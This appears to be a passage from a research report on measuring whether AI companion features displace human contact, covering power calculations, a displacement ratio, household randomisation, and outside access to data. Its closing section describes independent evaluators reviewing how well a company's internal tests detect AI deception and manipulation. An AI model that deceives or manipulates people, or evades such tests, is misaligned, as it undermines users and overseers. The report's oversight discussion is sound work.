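In the ChatGPT abstention experiment, the effect on loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations. If daily contact has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, an effect of that size would be 6 minutes a day. The number of people needed in each group is:

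*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With *d* = 0.10, *n* is about 1,570. Zhao and colleagues had planned for an effect of 0.30, which needs a ninth as many people.

Adjusting for each person's first diary reduces the number of people needed, because it removes some of the differences that existed before the study. If the correlation between the first and last diaries is *r*, the researchers can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*², and must then divide by the share of people who finish. The table uses the follow-up rates from Gershuny's British panel (66%) and the study of Character.AI users (37%).

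| Share who finish | Needed per group, no adjustment | Needed per group, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,570 | 1,180 |
| 66% | 2,380 | 1,780 |
| 37% | 4,230 | 3,170 |

Giving both groups the same diaries and payment should help with differential attrition, which recruiting more people does not correct. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, where every group had the same tasks, about 10% of people dropped out, and the researchers found no difference in dropout between groups.

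The company should also report effects separately for people who began the study lonely and those who did not, and for people with more and less social support. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between the effects on lonely and other users would require a sample four times as large, about 6,280 people per group, even if half of all users were lonely. Combining four yearly cohorts would provide that number. Comparing effects between two years takes about 3,140 people per group in each year.

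The true effect may also be smaller than 0.10. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a mental-health AI with university students. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, and it fell only slightly faster among students with the AI (β = −0.03).

### Estimating the displacement ratio

The table gives invented results for two versions of the study. In each version, 1,570 people per group complete the final diary. The memory feature adds 30 minutes of use a day in one version and 5 minutes in the other. Brackets show 95% intervals.

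| Daily minutes | Popular feature | Minor feature |
|---|---|---|
| AI use without the feature | 16 | 16 |
| AI use with the feature | 46 | 21 |
| Human contact without the feature | 120 | 120 |
| Human contact with the feature | 114 | 119 |
| Contact lost | 6 (1.8 to 10.2) | 1 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Displacement ratio | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) | 0.20 (−0.7 to 1.3) |

To get the interval for lost contact, researchers calculate the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is 60 × √(2 ÷ 1,570), or about 2.14 minutes. They then add and subtract 1.96 times that, or 4.2 minutes.

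The change in contact and the added AI use are both estimates, so the ratio has two sources of uncertainty. The table assumes a standard deviation of 40 minutes for AI use and uses Fieller's method, which keeps every ratio that fits the data. At a ratio of 0.30, for example, 30 extra minutes of AI use would reduce contact by 9 minutes. The estimated reduction for the popular feature is 6 minutes, and chance could explain the difference, so the interval includes 0.30.

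The two features have the same estimated ratio, but the result for the minor one is nearly useless because it is compatible both with AI use replacing human contact minute for minute and with a substantial increase in contact. Reliably detecting a 1-minute loss would take about 56,500 people per group. If a company expects a feature to change use only slightly, it would learn more about displacement by randomly delaying access to the whole app.

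The ratio may also be wrong if the feature changes what people use AI for. A companion that remembers a user's family problems might give better advice, and the user might stop asking her sister without spending any longer on the app. The ratio would then be too high, because it would include that loss but no added minutes to account for it. The 6-minute loss would still be a valid estimate of the feature's effect.

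### When the ratio misleads

The displacement ratio works best when a chatbot replaces an evening with other people, because the time spent on each is comparable. It works badly when a quick answer from a chatbot replaces asking someone for help. The table compares three invented products that each reduce human contact by 12 minutes a day.

| | Companion | Assistant | Faster assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
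| Added AI use, minutes a day | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Human contact lost, minutes a day | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Displacement ratio | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The faster assistant's ratio is 12 times the companion's, although users of both lose the same amount of contact. A company could halve its ratio by making answers take twice as long to read. The ratio would therefore be a poor target for regulators, and any company that reports it should also report the minutes of contact lost per user.

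For assistants, a ratio of requests would be more informative:

request displacement = fall in requests to people ÷ rise in requests to AI

If access to the assistant leads someone to ask AI 10 more questions a day and other people 1.5 fewer, the figure is 0.15, meaning that about one in seven of the new AI questions replaced a question to a person. If each lost conversation would have lasted 8 minutes, the user has lost the 12 minutes shown in the table. A company could lower this figure too, for example by prompting users to ask trivial questions, so it also needs to publish the fall in requests to people.

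Some of the time saved may go back to other people. Gershuny argued that a new technology usually changes a whole chain of work, errands and leisure, instead of moving time directly from one activity to another. For example, someone using an assistant might spend 12 fewer minutes a day with colleagues but leave work earlier and spend 8 more minutes with friends, for a net loss of 4 minutes. Researchers should report contact with colleagues, friends and family separately, because a total would show only the net loss.

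### Measuring effects on partners and friends

A study that follows only users collects no data from the people they stop seeing. Researchers could include them by randomising whole households. In Gershuny's British study, researchers asked every adult in each household to keep a diary. This shows that they can collect the necessary data, though not everyone will agree to provide it.

Suppose the researchers recruit couples in which both partners are willing to use the app. They give the memory feature to both partners in some couples, to one randomly chosen partner in others, and to neither in the rest. The table shows made-up figures for daily minutes of human contact.

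| Who has the feature | Partner A | Partner B | Total lost by the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 120 | 120 | – |
| A only | 114 | 116 | 10 |
| Both | 108 | 108 | 24 |

B has 116 minutes of contact when only A has the feature and 120 when neither does, so the effect on a partner without the feature is −4 minutes. B loses some time with A but makes up part of it by seeing friends. If the feature adds 30 minutes of AI use a day, A's displacement ratio is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.20. Including B's 4-minute loss raises the ratio to 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

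When both partners have the feature, each loses 12 minutes, twice what A loses when only A has it. An experiment that gave it to scattered individuals would therefore underestimate the effect of a general launch. In other cases it could overestimate the effect, for example if two partners who both use the app enjoy talking about it.

Randomising households takes more people than randomising individuals because partners tend to have similar social lives, so a second partner's diary adds less information than a stranger's would. The sample must be 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* times as large, where *m* is the number of people in each household or friend group and *ρ* is the correlation between their amounts of contact.

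| Unit | People in each | Assumed correlation | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1 | – | 1,570 |
| Couples | 2 | 0.4 | 2,200 |
| Friend groups | 8 | 0.2 | 3,770 |

Friend groups are harder to randomise than households because they overlap. If Jo belongs to a running club that gets the feature and a book club that does not, her habits affect both clubs. Student houses or small workplace teams would be easier to separate, though the results might not apply to older people or those who live alone.

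Partners and friends need to give their own consent. Each person should answer privately, and the diaries should record other people by codes such as "partner" or "friend 2" instead of names. The company should ask users whom they live with rather than infer it from their contacts or addresses. Couples who both volunteer may get on better than average, so the study could miss the relationships in which an AI companion does the most damage.

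### Giving outsiders access to the data

If a company runs the study itself, it can choose which results to publish. Measuring four outcomes at two follow-ups for three groups (all users, lonely users and those with little support) gives 24 results. Even if the feature had no effect, about one of the 24 would probably appear significant by chance, and a company could advertise it if it was favourable. The researchers should name one main outcome in advance, such as minutes with others at 12 months, and publish all 24.

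An outside team could also hold the diaries. The company would send the team each participant's minutes and categories of use under a code number, but the text of conversations would never leave the company. The company would not see the diaries or loneliness scores, which it could otherwise use to identify its loneliest users and sell to them.

AI companies began giving outsiders deeper access in late 2026, though not to study effects on human relationships. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-like access to the company. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It also said evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess.

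In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of such access, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

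That reason for redaction would hardly apply to a study of displacement, because knowing how many minutes users spend with friends does not help a rival build a better model. A company might still want to hide how many users leave or how long they stay. It could agree to publish percentages instead of totals, but it should not be able to redact the effects on human contact.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) who will examine areas such as its safeguards and the alignment of its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

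OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

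Six weeks might be long enough for an outside team to check how accurately a company's software detects social conversations. A study with a 12-month follow-up needs a contract that lasts until the final results are out, so the company cannot end the study if the 3-month diary results are unfavorable. The contract should also cover what happens if the company is sold or shut down, as Character.AI may be. Participants would keep the right to withdraw and have their data deleted, and the researchers would report how many people in each group did so.
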